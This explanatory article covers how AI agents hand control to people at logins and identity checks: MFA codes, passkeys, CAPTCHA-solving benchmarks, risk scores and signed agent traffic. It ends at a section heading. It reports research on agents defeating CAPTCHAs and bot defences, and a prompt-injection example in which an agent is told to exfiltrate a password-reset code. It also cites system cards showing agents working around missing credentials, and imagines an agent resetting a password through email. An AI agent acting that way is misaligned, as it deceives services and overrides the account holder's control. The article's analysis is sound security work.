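# Handing control between AI agents and people at login and identity checks

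## What happens when an AI agent reaches a login

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps by operating a browser, a whole computer or software tools. Someone types a request, such as booking a table or renewing a parking permit, and the agent opens the pages, fills in the forms and reports back. But much of what people want done online requires a login, which is meant to establish that a particular person is there. An identity check is any point where a service requires proof of who is acting, or proof that a human is present, before it continues. At such a check, the agent has to stop, a person has to act, and the agent then has to resume the task. This whole transfer is called a "handoff".

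Suppose a household suspects it pays too much for electricity, and the account holder asks an agent to move the account to a cheaper plan. The supplier publishes its plans, but the household's current plan, its yearly consumption and the button that changes the contract are behind a login that requires a password and a code sent by text message. This is an ordinary task for agents. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* includes signing in to a utility account and comparing plans among its sample tasks.

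### How an agent works through a site

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind one of the company's first agents, describes a loop of perception, reasoning and action. Software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the material the model uses to produce its next output. The model reasons about what to do next, considering past screenshots and actions as well. It then chooses to click, scroll or type, and a virtual mouse and keyboard carry out the action. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the model decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

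On the supplier's site, the agent might open the page of plans and note the prices. To find out what the household pays now, it clicks on "My account", and the next screenshot shows two empty boxes and a button marked "Sign in". The agent can type into those boxes, but it has no password, and developers also train agents to stop here. For example, OpenAI trained Operator, its first browser agent, to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs), according to *Introducing Operator* (2025).

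Agents can also read a site without screenshots. Six months later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented an agent that also had a text-only browser, a command line and direct access to APIs, which let one program request data or actions from another. The agent follows the same loop whichever of these it uses.

### Logins, sessions and cookies

A login combines two checks that are worth keeping separate, one of who someone is and one of what they are allowed to do. Suppose a grandmother comes to collect a child from school. The secretary looks at her passport to confirm who she is, then looks at a list of names from the parents to see whether the child may leave with her. Her name may be missing from the list even though her passport is genuine, and a parent can add it by phone without any change to the passport.

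Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what that person, or something acting for them, may do. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), authentication establishes that a claimant is a subscriber the service already knows. Some software keeps the two steps separate. With "Sign in with ChatGPT", which began to roll out on 29 July 2026, a partner service receives only the user's name, email address and profile picture, and the user reviews and approves each plugin's access in a separate step, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). An ordinary website login rarely separates them, so whoever gets through an electricity supplier's login, for example, can usually do everything the account allows.

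Proof of identity comes in three kinds: something a person knows (a password), something a person holds (a phone or a hardware key) and something a person is (a fingerprint or a face). Multi-factor authentication, or MFA, requires at least two of them. The supplier's login meets this minimum with a password, which the person knows, and a text message, which shows that the person holds the right phone. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a person's device or password manager keeps. It signs a login only for the right website and only after a local gesture such as a touch or a PIN. The person has all of these proofs, and the agent does not.

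After a login, the website keeps a signed-in state, called a session, so that the person doesn't have to log in again at every click. The session depends on a secret shared by the browser and the service. NIST prefers sessions to repeated logins because people who must log in constantly find workarounds, such as storing their credentials somewhere handy, that defeat the purpose of the check. A session ends after a logout or a period of inactivity, and a service can extend it by having the person repeat some or all of the login. The service can also require an extra identity check during a session, called a step-up check, when something sensitive or suspicious occurs.

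A site usually maintains the session with a cookie, a small piece of data that it stores in the browser and that the browser sends back with each request. In guidance to an earlier edition of its standard, NIST described cookies as by far the most common mechanism. A valid cookie shows the site that somebody logged in from this browser earlier, but not whether a person or a program is clicking now. This makes handoffs possible, because the account holder is needed only for the login and the agent can then continue in the same session. It also makes the cookie valuable to a thief, who can use it to enter the account without the password or the second factor, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out.

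### Where the agent runs

Whether the agent meets a login at all depends on what it inherits, and that depends on where it runs.

A cloud browser runs on the agent provider's computers. According to OpenAI, the one in ChatGPT keeps its own cookies and sessions and doesn't use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing logins in the user's personal browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the same separation and a practical benefit of it, which is that the work continues after the user closes the app or switches off the computer. Because the two browsers are separate, the electricity supplier's website receives no cookie from the cloud browser and shows it the login page. Later tasks may go more smoothly, because the cloud browser can keep the session until it expires or the user clears it.

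An agent in the user's own browser, by contrast, starts with whatever sessions the person already has open. If the account holder looked at a bill that morning, the agent may go straight to the account page, and no handoff happens until the supplier asks for a step-up check. OpenAI's Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, partly reproduced this setup at launch by inviting new users to import their saved passwords and browsing history, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI has since dropped Atlas, and *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs its users to a desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI says the extension has also supported Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi since 31 August 2026.

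The remaining route is for the agent to bypass the website's pages and call the service's API with a delegated token, a limited, expiring credential that lets it act for a person without that person's password or session. The person logs in at the service once and approves a set of permissions, and the agent can then do whatever those permissions cover. They may not cover everything the task needs. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent in 2025 could use its connectors (links to apps such as Gmail) to summarise an inbox or find a free slot in a calendar, but it still needed the user to log in through the browser before it could take action on those sites.

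Coverage is growing quickly. When OpenAI launched its always-on personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that they could connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* later gave a figure of over 10,000 plugins. A regional electricity supplier may well not be among them, in which case the agent has to use a browser. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT itself decides whether to use a connected app or the cloud browser, so the user does not necessarily choose.

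### The six stages of a handoff

Assume that the household's agent works in a cloud browser, where it inherits nothing and the handoff happens in full. It has six stages.

1. Recognise the check. The latest screenshot shows the supplier's login form, and the agent has to identify it as one. A newsletter sign-up can look much the same, and so can a forged login page at a similar address.
2. Stop. The agent leaves the boxes empty and suspends the task. The prices it has already collected, and its place on the site, have to survive the wait.
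3. Call the person. A message in the chat or a notification on the phone tells the account holder that the supplier requires a login. She may be in a meeting, or asleep.
4. Let the person act. She enters the password, waits for the text message and enters the code before it expires. If she does this by directly controlling the agent's browser, this stage is a takeover. Other designs give her a separate form, or let her approve from another device.
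5. Hand back. She indicates that she has finished, and control returns to the agent.
6. Resume. The agent takes a fresh screenshot, finds the account page where the login form used to be, and goes on to compare the household's plan with the prices it noted earlier.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which is no longer available, followed this pattern closely. According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused at a login and prompted the user to take over its virtual browser. It captured no screenshots while the user was in control. When the user handed control back, the agent tried to continue from the earlier state of the work. OpenAI warned that this could fail, in which case the agent might have to set up the run again or prompt the user again.

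A login differs from most of the other reasons an agent stops to ask a person something. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, part of an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, records that the agent could ask the user for feedback and, in some cases, continue on its own if none came. An agent may be able to make a sensible guess about which plan a household prefers, but it can't guess a password, so the task waits until someone responds.

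The agent may need the account holder again after it has logged in. Suppose it finds a plan that would save money and reaches the button that confirms the change. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for the user's confirmation in the chat before actions that would create a financial or legal commitment. This safeguard comes from the agent's provider, and the supplier never sees it. The supplier may run its own check at the same point, such as a second text message, and the handoff then starts again from the first stage. The account holder can therefore get two requests within a minute that look alike on her phone, one asking for her consent and the other for proof of her identity.

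### From takeover to a sign-in form

OpenAI has documented in some detail how the handoffs in its products changed. It released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. In takeover mode, users typed sensitive information directly into the remote browser, and OpenAI stated that Operator neither collected the input nor took screenshots of it. Operator declined some tasks altogether, including banking transactions. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which kept takeover mode. OpenAI noted that cookies now persisted under each website's own policy, so users might not need to log in again on a repeat visit.

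On 9 July 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. Its cloud browser at first handled only public pages, which looked like a retreat because Operator had offered more a year and a half earlier. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser didn't accept credentials or work with password managers, and the task stopped if a site required sign-in. On the household's errand, the agent would have collected public prices but stopped at the supplier's login page, without learning what the household was paying.

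On 25 August 2026, ChatGPT Work began showing users a secure form for their username and password when it reached a login on a supported site. If the site required a security code, a further step asked for it. ChatGPT Work then continued in the signed-in session. OpenAI offered the feature on its Plus and Pro plans and suggested, among other uses, having it work out the utilities for a new apartment and sign up for the right plan. The older product is no longer available, and a later version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work instead.

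With dots, the person has even less to do at a login. Some time after the September launch, OpenAI announced that a dot can, with the user's approval, fill in a login from the user's 1Password vault or ChatGPT's own password manager. The password manager acts as a credential broker, meaning it enters the login after the person approves and does not show the model the secret. The account holder would then approve the login instead of typing it, but the supplier's text message would still go to her phone.

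It is hard to establish how many people use AI agents at logins. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index found that 24 of its 30 agents had launched or received major agentic updates in 2024 and 2025. It placed browser agents at levels 4 to 5 on its scale of autonomy, with little user intervention once a task is under way, so a login is one of the few moments when a person rejoins the task. For 2026, iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* gives OpenAI's own count of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. These figures indicate the size of the possible audience, not how many people have let an agent sign in somewhere. Websites are badly placed to count these people. Leon Staufer, one of the researchers behind the index, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that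 website operators can no longer tell a human visitor from a legitimate agent or from a bot that copies their content.

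## Why identity checks stop an agent

When the household's agent reaches the electricity supplier's login page, it may be unable to continue, or it may have good reason not to. Without the account holder's phone, it cannot get the code that the supplier texts to her. An agent that can read her messages can enter the code, but the supplier sends it to check that she is present, and an agent that enters it on its own falsely indicates that she is. More capable software can make up for a missing phone, but it doesn't help with a check meant to establish that a person is present.

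### Passwords and one-time codes

A password shows that whoever types it knows a secret attached to the account, so an agent passes the check if somebody gives it the password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's staff, treats this as ordinary credential sharing, which security professionals have warned against for as long as passwords have existed. Once the account holder and her agent use the same password, the supplier can no longer tell which of them changed the contract. According to the post, businesses that serve consumers can do little about this because they have almost no control over the agent's identity and may struggle to distinguish it from the customer.

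The codes in an authenticator app seem to depend on the phone, but they really depend on a secret that the phone stores. When the account holder sets up the app, the service shows her a QR code that contains a long key, and the app and the service each keep a copy. To log in, the app combines the key with the current time, and the service performs the same calculation and compares the results. The code changes every 30 seconds, as Browser Use's *How to Authenticate AI Web Agents*, a guide from a company that makes browser agents, explains. In the usual method:

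code = last six digits of H(K, ⌊t / 30⌋)

Here K is the key, t is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and H is a keyed hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can predict without K. A code from 12:00:10 is still current at 12:00:29. At 12:00:30 the value in the brackets goes up by one and the code changes. The service sends nothing to the phone, so the app works without a signal.

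A correct code therefore proves that whoever entered it had access to the key within the last half-minute or so. An agent that has the key can generate valid codes indefinitely, while one without it would have to guess from a million possibilities in very little time. Browser Use's developer documentation, *2FA*, recommends giving the agent the key when customers want to log in with no human involved. Its example puts the key in the agent's written instructions. The company's guide describes a more careful method, in which other software replaces a placeholder in the instructions with the code, so the model never handles the key.

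In both arrangements, the site receives a valid second factor without anyone picking up a phone. Software now stores the factor that the account holder used to hold, often right next to the password. People who keep their passwords and code generator in the same password manager have already weakened the check in a similar way, but they still have to unlock the manager themselves.

A texted code goes only to the account holder's phone, which the cloud browser can't access, so the account holder has to pass the code on or enter it before it expires. Emailed codes are much easier for an agent to get. Browser Use gives each session its own mailbox, and it suggests that developers who automate tasks for clients ask them to forward a service's verification emails to an inbox the agent can read. The company presents forwarding as a privacy measure because the agent sees only the forwarded messages,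 and forwarding does expose less email than connecting the client's whole mailbox. But a forwarding rule stays in place until somebody removes it, and a code that software collects on its own is no longer evidence that a person was present.

The same documentation describes a handoff as an alternative. The agent enters the username and password, a person enters the code in a live view of the browser, and the agent continues. Of the options Browser Use lists for handling codes, only this one keeps the second factor as a separate check at every login.

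### Push approvals

With a push approval, the service sends a request to an app on a registered phone, and the person taps a button to accept. The tap shows that somebody with access to that phone agreed to a login. An agent in a cloud browser can't tap the button, so it has to wait.

The person approving a login is the weak point. NIST describes attacks in which an attacker sends someone so many login requests that they approve one without thinking, and it warns that agents that ask for permission too often teach people the same habit. Number matching makes blind approval harder by requiring the person to enter in the app a short number shown on the login page. Someone who receives an unexpected request doesn't have that page open, so they have no number to enter.

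Number matching works because the person approving the login is normally looking at the page that shows the number. In a handoff, that page is open in the agent's browser. The account holder can view it during a takeover, or the agent can send her the number in the chat. If she relies on the chat, she can approve the login without seeing the page, and entering the number proves only that she received a message. She would be in much the same position if a fraudster phoned her and read out a number.

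### Passkeys

Passkeys are harder to reconcile with a remote agent than any of the checks above, for reasons that lie in their design. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) is the standard that governs how websites and browsers use them. The World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains many of the web's technical standards, published the current version on 25 August 2026. A passkey login works as follows:

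1. At registration, the person's device or password manager creates a pair of keys for the supplier's website. The supplier receives the public key. The private key stays with the authenticator, the standard's term for the hardware or software that manages it.
2. At each login, the supplier's server sends a challenge, a fresh string of random bytes.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the authenticator, together with the address of the website that made the request.
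4. The person makes the local gesture on the authenticator.
5. The authenticator signs the response with the private key, and the supplier checks the signature against the public key it has on file.

Each passkey belongs to one domain. In W3C's example, a page at login.example.com may use passkeys registered for that address or for example.com, but not those for m.login.example.com. The browser supplies the address, so a forged page at a similar address can't obtain a signature that the supplier would accept, even if the person doesn't notice the misspelling. The same page could easily collect a password and a texted code. W3C also expects the authenticator never to expose the private key to anyone, even the authenticator's owner, so the account holder can't paste a passkey into a chat with the agent as she could a password.

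W3C distinguishes two kinds of gesture. A test of user presence is typically a simple touch and gives a yes or a no. User verification is meant to tell users apart and requires more, such as a fingerprint or a PIN. Over several logins, it shows that the same user made the gesture each time, but it doesn't identify that user by name. A couple who share a tablet and its PIN count as one user.

The standard describes a passkey login as proof of the user's presence and consent, but this holds only if the authenticator requires a gesture from the user. W3C permits software-only authenticators and some that keep keys on a server. Playwright's *Credentials* documents one for software tests that answers passkey requests without a real device. A service that needs to distinguish between authenticators can request attestation, which is signed evidence from the authenticator of its origin and properties.

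### Why a phone's passkey may not work in a cloud browser

If the supplier accepts passkeys and the account holder keeps hers on her phone, she can log in on her own laptop by scanning a QR code on its screen with the phone and confirming with a fingerprint. FIDO Alliance's *Proximity Exchange Protocol* (2026), a working draft from the industry body that develops passkey standards, describes the exchange between the two devices. The QR code contains a public key and a secret. After the scan, the phone broadcasts a short encrypted message over Bluetooth, and the laptop has to receive it and match it to the QR code before the two can open a secure channel. Later messages may travel over the internet, but the Bluetooth message has to reach the laptop directly. A laptop that has already been in contact with the phone can skip the QR code but still has to receive the Bluetooth message.

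The Bluetooth signal proves that the two devices are close together. Without it, FIDO Alliance explains, a malicious website could display a QR code and persuade someone to scan it. Requiring the signal makes this attack much harder because the attacker also needs a Bluetooth radio near the victim. Tim Cappalli, one of the draft's contributors, gave the same reason on a developers' mailing list in his reply to Zhao's *Is the BLE advertisement message really necessary?* (2023). He said that people can scan a QR code from far away and that software can display one in a remote session.

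A takeover of a cloud browser is a remote session. The QR code appears in the provider's browser, and the account holder scans it from the live view on her own screen. Her phone then broadcasts a signal from where she is, but the computer that has to receive it is in a data centre. The login fails even though she is the right person, with the right phone, on the right website, because the protocol can't distinguish an honest takeover from the remote attack it is meant to prevent. The FIDO draft doesn't mention cloud browsers, so this is an inference, but it follows directly from the requirement that the browser's own machine receive the signal.

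A phone's passkey may not work in a remote browser, but a provider can build a way around the problem. AWS's *Using WebAuthn redirection in remote browser sessions* describes a workplace remote browser that forwards the passkey request to the user's own device, if the organisation has enabled the feature and configured the local browser. The user approves the request there, and the remote browser completes the login. Browserbase, which rents cloud browsers to developers, says in its documentation that its automated sessions don't support the user interaction that passkeys require. If the account holder's agent runs in such a browser, she will have to use another login method. The supplier probably offers a password and a texted code, but those lack the passkey's protection against forged pages.

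### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA does not establish who the visitor is, because someone other than the account holder could solve it. It is also the only visible check that a model might pass without a secret or a device, if it is good enough at puzzles.

In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models could solve ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated environment, including distorted text, sliders, jigsaws and sequences of icons to be clicked in order. The models had to look at the page, then click and drag until they submitted an answer or ran out of time. The researchers also placed the puzzles on cluttered pages with decoys and made some puzzles harder. In a further version, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle.

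| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
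| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The averages for clean and cluttered pages cover all ten kinds of CAPTCHA, while those for harder puzzles cover five and those for the process check cover eight.

Four of the eight models scored 100% on distorted text, the oldest form of CAPTCHA, so it no longer keeps strong models out. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, and the best model succeeded 55.5% of the time. Checking the models' actions as well as their answers changed the results most. With this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% across the same eight kinds of puzzle, and from 96.5% to zero on one that required restoring a scrambled picture. A model can evidently reach the right answer through a series of actions that the researchers' rules reject.

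These figures call for some caution. Song and colleagues wrote the rules for the process check themselves and did not try to reproduce a commercial service's full bot detection. Individual results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. For example, GPT-5.4 solved 68.5% of the sliders on a clean page but 100% on a cluttered one. All eight models predate those released in the summer and autumn of 2026, so current rates may well be higher.

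How well a browser agent gets past live bot checks depends heavily on what is built into the product. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on seven login pages protected by four widely used defences: hCaptcha, two generations of Google's reCaptcha, and Cloudflare's Turnstile. Each agent had 20 attempts per page. Manus, a commercial agent, passed none of them. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern got through several of the visible puzzles, and both companies document their own CAPTCHA-solving systems. Ousat and colleagues conclude that such specialised tools mattered more than the underlying model's reasoning ability.

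They also tested seven commercial services that solve CAPTCHAs for at most $5 per thousand. Every service that supported the older reCaptcha or Turnstile solved it in all 100 trials. A solved CAPTCHA of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the visitor is human, whether or not agents can solve it themselves.

A supplier that puts a CAPTCHA in front of its login has still made clear that it doesn't want automated visitors there, and an agent that solves the puzzle overrides that decision. The agent therefore has a reason to stop, however often it can solve such puzzles. Handing the puzzle to the account holder doesn't fully resolve the problem, because the check correctly detects a human but the agent resumes clicking a moment later.

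### Risk scores

Many sites now score each visit in the background instead of showing a puzzle, using signals such as the network address, the device, the browser's stored data and the way the visitor moves through the page. The newer version of reCaptcha gives each session a score between 0.0 and 1.0, with a default threshold of 0.5, and a site can block visits that score too low or require a further check. Ousat and colleagues looked for the four defences on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found at least one of them on roughly a tenth. About two-thirds of those sites used the score-based reCaptcha. The share of sites using any of the four is probably higher than a tenth, because sites tend to put these defences on their login and checkout pages.

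The paid solving services, which solve puzzles reliably, reached a passing score on this version only 23% of the time on average. Among the ready-made agents, only a browser extension running in a person's own signed-in Chrome passed consistently. To find out why, Ousat and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed the browser. Browser Use and Skyvern failed all 20 attempts in each configuration where the browser had little or no history, but passed at least 18 out of 20 with a browser and Google account that somebody had used normally for a long time. Results on Turnstile depended more on how the agent operated the browser.

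An agent did the clicking in every case, so the score largely measured whether the browser and the account had an ordinary history, not whether a person was present. The household's agent might therefore pass unnoticed in the account holder's own browser but be refused in a new cloud browser. If the supplier distrusts the cloud browser's address and history, a takeover by the account holder may not help. She can solve a puzzle or enter a code, but the address and history stay the same.

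### Signed agent traffic

CAPTCHAs and risk scores are both meant to separate people from programs, so they put a legitimate agent in the same category as a thief's script. An agent can instead identify itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes how the company does this with Web Bot Auth, a method software uses to sign its requests to websites. Each request from the cloud browser carries a digital signature and a header that names ChatGPT as the source. OpenAI publishes the matching public keys at a fixed address, so the supplier's firewall can fetch the key and use it to verify that the request came from ChatGPT. Several large security and hosting companies, including Cloudflare and Akamai, check these signatures automatically, and a site's owner can then set a rule that lets the traffic through.

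A signed request is much better evidence than a browser's self-description, which any program can copy. But it proves only which software is calling, not which person the software is acting for. ChatGPT's requests would carry valid signatures whether it was acting for the account holder or for a stranger who had stolen her password. The supplier would still need the login to know whose contract it is dealing with. OpenAI's timeline shows that signing requests and logging in are separate, since the cloud browser was already signing its requests when it still could not sign in to websites.

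An allowlist also depends on the site's owner. If the supplier doesn't know about Web Bot Auth, or if an intermediate server removes the signature, the agent looks like any other unfamiliar visitor. A malicious bot can also leave its requests unsigned and try to pass as a person, so the supplier still needs its other defences.

A credential that identifies both the agent and the person behind it would fill the gap. NIST reports that standards bodies such as FIDO are looking at authenticators for agents that could be tied to a user's identity, but that this work is still in its early phases.

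### Recognising a check and deciding to stop

An agent usually recognises an identity check by the same evidence a person would use: a box labelled "Password", a request for a six-digit code, or a grid of photographs. Some providers add software that looks for login forms directly. According to Browser Use's guide, Steel, one such provider, detects the form when a session reaches a login page and fills in stored credentials. Passkey requests should be easier to detect reliably because the website has to call a specific browser function to make one.

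When a supplier refuses a login because of a risk score, the agent may see only an error or a reloaded login page. It can't easily tell whether it has failed a hidden check, entered something wrong or found a broken site. If it mistakes the refusal for a temporary fault, it might try again several times, which could look even more suspicious to the supplier.

Recognizing a CAPTCHA doesn't by itself make an agent stop. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, Manus and another agent, BrowserOS, often identified the CAPTCHA correctly, then tried to solve it and failed. The researchers had told the agents to solve any challenge they met, so these attempts are weak evidence of what the agents would do for an ordinary user. Perplexity's Comet received the same instruction, but in every trial it refused to fill in or submit the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Ousat and colleagues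 attribute the refusals to a safety policy rather than a lack of ability.

OpenAI trained Operator to stop at identity checks, while at Perplexity stopping appears to be a product policy. In Browser Use's example of a handoff, the developer's task tells the agent to enter the password and "then stop before 2FA". A written instruction like this is the easiest of the three to add or leave out, and Browser Use will generate the 2FA code itself if the developer supplies the key.

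Sometimes an agent recognises the obstacle and looks for a way around it instead of asking anyone. System cards published in 2026, which are developers' reports on how a new model behaved in testing, include cases of agents doing this when they lacked a permission or a credential. NIST also warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access than anyone intended. On the household's errand, an agent with access to the account holder's email could click "Forgot password", open the supplier's message and choose a new password. It would then be past the first half of the login, and the account holder might learn of it only when the supplier's text message arrived on her phone.

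## Letting a person sign in inside the agent's browser

The quickest way for the account holder to get her agent past the supplier's login is to type the password into the chat. Wang writes in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* that people often take shortcuts like this so the task doesn't stop while the agent waits for them. Wang is an executive at 1Password, which sells a password manager, and gives no figures. But OpenAI evidently expects the habit too, since it tells users of its cloud browser never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation.

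A password pasted into the chat enters the model's context and stays in the chat history. It can also be stolen through prompt injection, in which someone places text in a page, message or file that an agent reads as instructions. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that, while looking for a restaurant, reads a malicious comment directing it to fetch a password-reset code from the user's email and send it to another website. An agent can't reveal a password it never had, so developers have looked for ways to complete a login without showing the password to the model.

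Four designs are in use. In a live takeover, the person types the password into the agent's browser. With a secure sign-in form, she types it there instead, and the form passes it to the browser. A credential broker, such as a password manager, fills in the login after she approves. With a reused login, nobody enters anything, because the agent's browser already has a valid session.

### Live takeover

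ChatGPT agent, the OpenAI product that ChatGPT Work replaced, used live takeover for logins. The user chose "Take over browser" from a menu and typed the password and any verification code into the website's own page. OpenAI's software took no screenshots until the user returned control.

Most login pages hide the password behind dots, but they show the username and often the texted code. Without the pause in screenshots, the agent could have captured both. OpenAI kept the agent's screenshots in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, and then took up to 90 days to delete them from its systems. A limited number of authorised staff and outside service providers could view them, for example to investigate abuse.

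The pause ends when the user returns control, so the agent can see whatever is on the screen at that moment. If the user logs in, opens the page with her bank details and then hands back control, the agent's next screenshot will show those details. The agent also has no record of what she did during the pause, which complicates the next part of the task.

Developers who build their own agents can rent browsers with a similar feature. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes a handoff in which the developer's program requests a link to a live view of the browser tab and sends it to a person, perhaps by email or Slack. The program also sends an instruction, such as "Please log in", and waits. The person opens the link, tries to follow the instruction, and clicks "Done" or "Failed". The program then continues or reports the failure.

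The handoff and the link have separate time limits. The developer can limit the handoff to at most 30 minutes or set no limit. The link expires after five minutes by default and can last up to an hour. In Cloudflare's sample code, the link lasts five minutes but the program waits ten, so someone who sees the message after seven minutes may find that the link has expired while the program is still waiting.

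Cloudflare doesn't claim that the program stops reading the page during the takeover. In one of its examples, while the person logs in to GitHub, the program detects success by repeatedly checking a hidden field that GitHub fills with the username after login. A program that can read the page could presumably also take a screenshot of it. Live takeover keeps a secret from the model only if the developer stops the program from capturing the page, as OpenAI says it did.

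Takeover works for the widest range of checks because the person uses the real page. She can enter a texted code, solve a CAPTCHA, or approve a push request on her phone while the page stays open. A passkey on her phone will usually fail because the phone is out of Bluetooth range of the machine running the browser. A supplier may also block the sign-in if it distrusts the remote browser's IP address.

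### How long a takeover takes

The most specific figures on takeovers come from Alibaba Cloud, which sells a service that allows them. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes the service, which rents out isolated virtual machines, including desktops, phones and browsers. An agent controls the machine through code, and a person can take over at any time through a live view of its screen. Both work in the same session, so pages stay open and logins stay active when control changes.

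Taking over the agent's browser is only practical if the screen responds quickly to the person's input. AgentBay uses its own streaming method, which sends only the changed parts of the screen and adapts to the quality of the network. A click took 117 milliseconds to produce a visible result, compared with 122 for Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol, a difference few people would notice. The gap was much larger on a bad connection. When the network lost a tenth of incoming data packets during web browsing, about 16% of AgentBay's frames arrived late, compared with 96% for Microsoft's protocol. This would matter to an account holder who gets the request somewhere with a weak signal, such as on a train.

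Piao and colleagues then gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 three kinds of obstacle in Chrome, first alone and then with the option to request a takeover:

| Obstacle | Agent alone | With takeover | Average time for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text hidden by a floating advertisement | 27% | 97% | 5–8 seconds |
| CAPTCHA | 64% | 95% | 15–20 seconds |
| Password | No access to the password | 100% | Not given separately |

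The agent alone failed 36% of the CAPTCHAs. The password row is little evidence of its ability, because the researchers deliberately withheld the password and the agent could not log in without it.

There are good reasons to treat these numbers as illustrations. Piao and colleagues were testing their own employer's product, and they describe the evaluation in their list of contributions as "with hypothetical data". They don't explain which figures are hypothetical, and the rest of the paper presents the results as measurements. They also don't report how many attempts they made, how many people took part or which CAPTCHAs they used. Tests by Song and colleagues showed that the choice of CAPTCHA can change the result completely.

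The paper's conclusions are also stronger than its results support. The advertised improvement of "more than 48%" is the relative gain on CAPTCHAs, from 64% to 95%, or 31 percentage points. In a separate test of 14 easy web tasks, an agent completed six in AgentBay (42.86%) and five on a physical machine (35.71%). Piao and colleagues take this one-task difference as proof that agents do better in their system.

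Fifteen to twenty seconds is a poor estimate of how long the household's agent would wait, though it is still a believable time for someone to solve a CAPTCHA that is already in front of them. The account holder first has to notice the request, open the browser view and work out what the agent wants, and Piao and colleagues don't say whether their times include any of this. She then has to enter a password and wait for a text message.

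### A secure sign-in form

OpenAI's current cloud browser keeps live takeover for when the agent gets stuck, but handles ordinary logins with a form. On the household's errand, it would work as follows:

1. ChatGPT asks the account holder for permission to visit the supplier's website. This is the default. She can instead let ChatGPT approve addresses that seem safe, or allow every website, which OpenAI advises against.
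2. The cloud browser reaches the supplier's login page, and ChatGPT pauses.
3. Before she sees any request, a second model reviews it. This model checks the request and the place where her details would go for signs of phishing or deception.
4. ChatGPT shows her the sign-in form with the website's address and a preview. She can also inspect the live page.
5. She enters her username and password, which go directly to the cloud browser.
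6. The supplier texts a code to her phone, and she enters it in a further step.
7. The supplier's website accepts the login and gives the cloud browser a session. ChatGPT continues from there, reads her current plan and yearly consumption, and compares them with the prices it found earlier.

Her permission to visit the website doesn't cover a change of contract, which still needs her separate confirmation.

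The form saves the user from having to operate a remote web page on a small screen. It also adds the review model, which OpenAI did not mention for takeovers in ChatGPT agent. But the review is hard to assess from outside because OpenAI doesn't report how many forged pages the model catches or how many genuine ones it blocks. OpenAI also warns that its safeguards don't eliminate every risk.

OpenAI says the model can't see the username and password entered in the form and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. But the cloud browser, which runs on a computer OpenAI provides, still receives them. The account holder therefore has to trust the company with her password for at least as long as the login takes.

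It is less clear whether the model sees the texted code. OpenAI mentions only the username and password in its statement, although it also tells users to keep security codes out of the chat. The German technology site ifun.de, in *ChatGPT Work*, lists the security code among the details the user enters and reports, citing OpenAI, that the model doesn't see them. If the model did see a code, the damage would probably be small, because a code expires quickly while a password may remain valid for years. The site also reports that password managers work with the form. If so, the account holder could fill it in with the one she already uses.

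A MacStories reviewer tried the feature the day after its launch and couldn't get it to work in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login. At other times ChatGPT asked him to take over, but the screen froze or the login panel never appeared. The feature worked better on an iPhone. On a site with a simple username and password, the form appeared, the login succeeded and the agent answered his questions. Apple's dashboard for affiliate links showed a CAPTCHA, so he took over and got through after several challenges.

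This is one person's experience of a new product, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since. But it is the closest thing to an independent test of takeover in the evidence here, and it conflicts with AgentBay's near-perfect success rates. The reviewer was willing to sign in and had the right password, but he failed several times because the browser view didn't work. He didn't time the takeovers or count the failures, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with AgentBay's.

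### A credential broker

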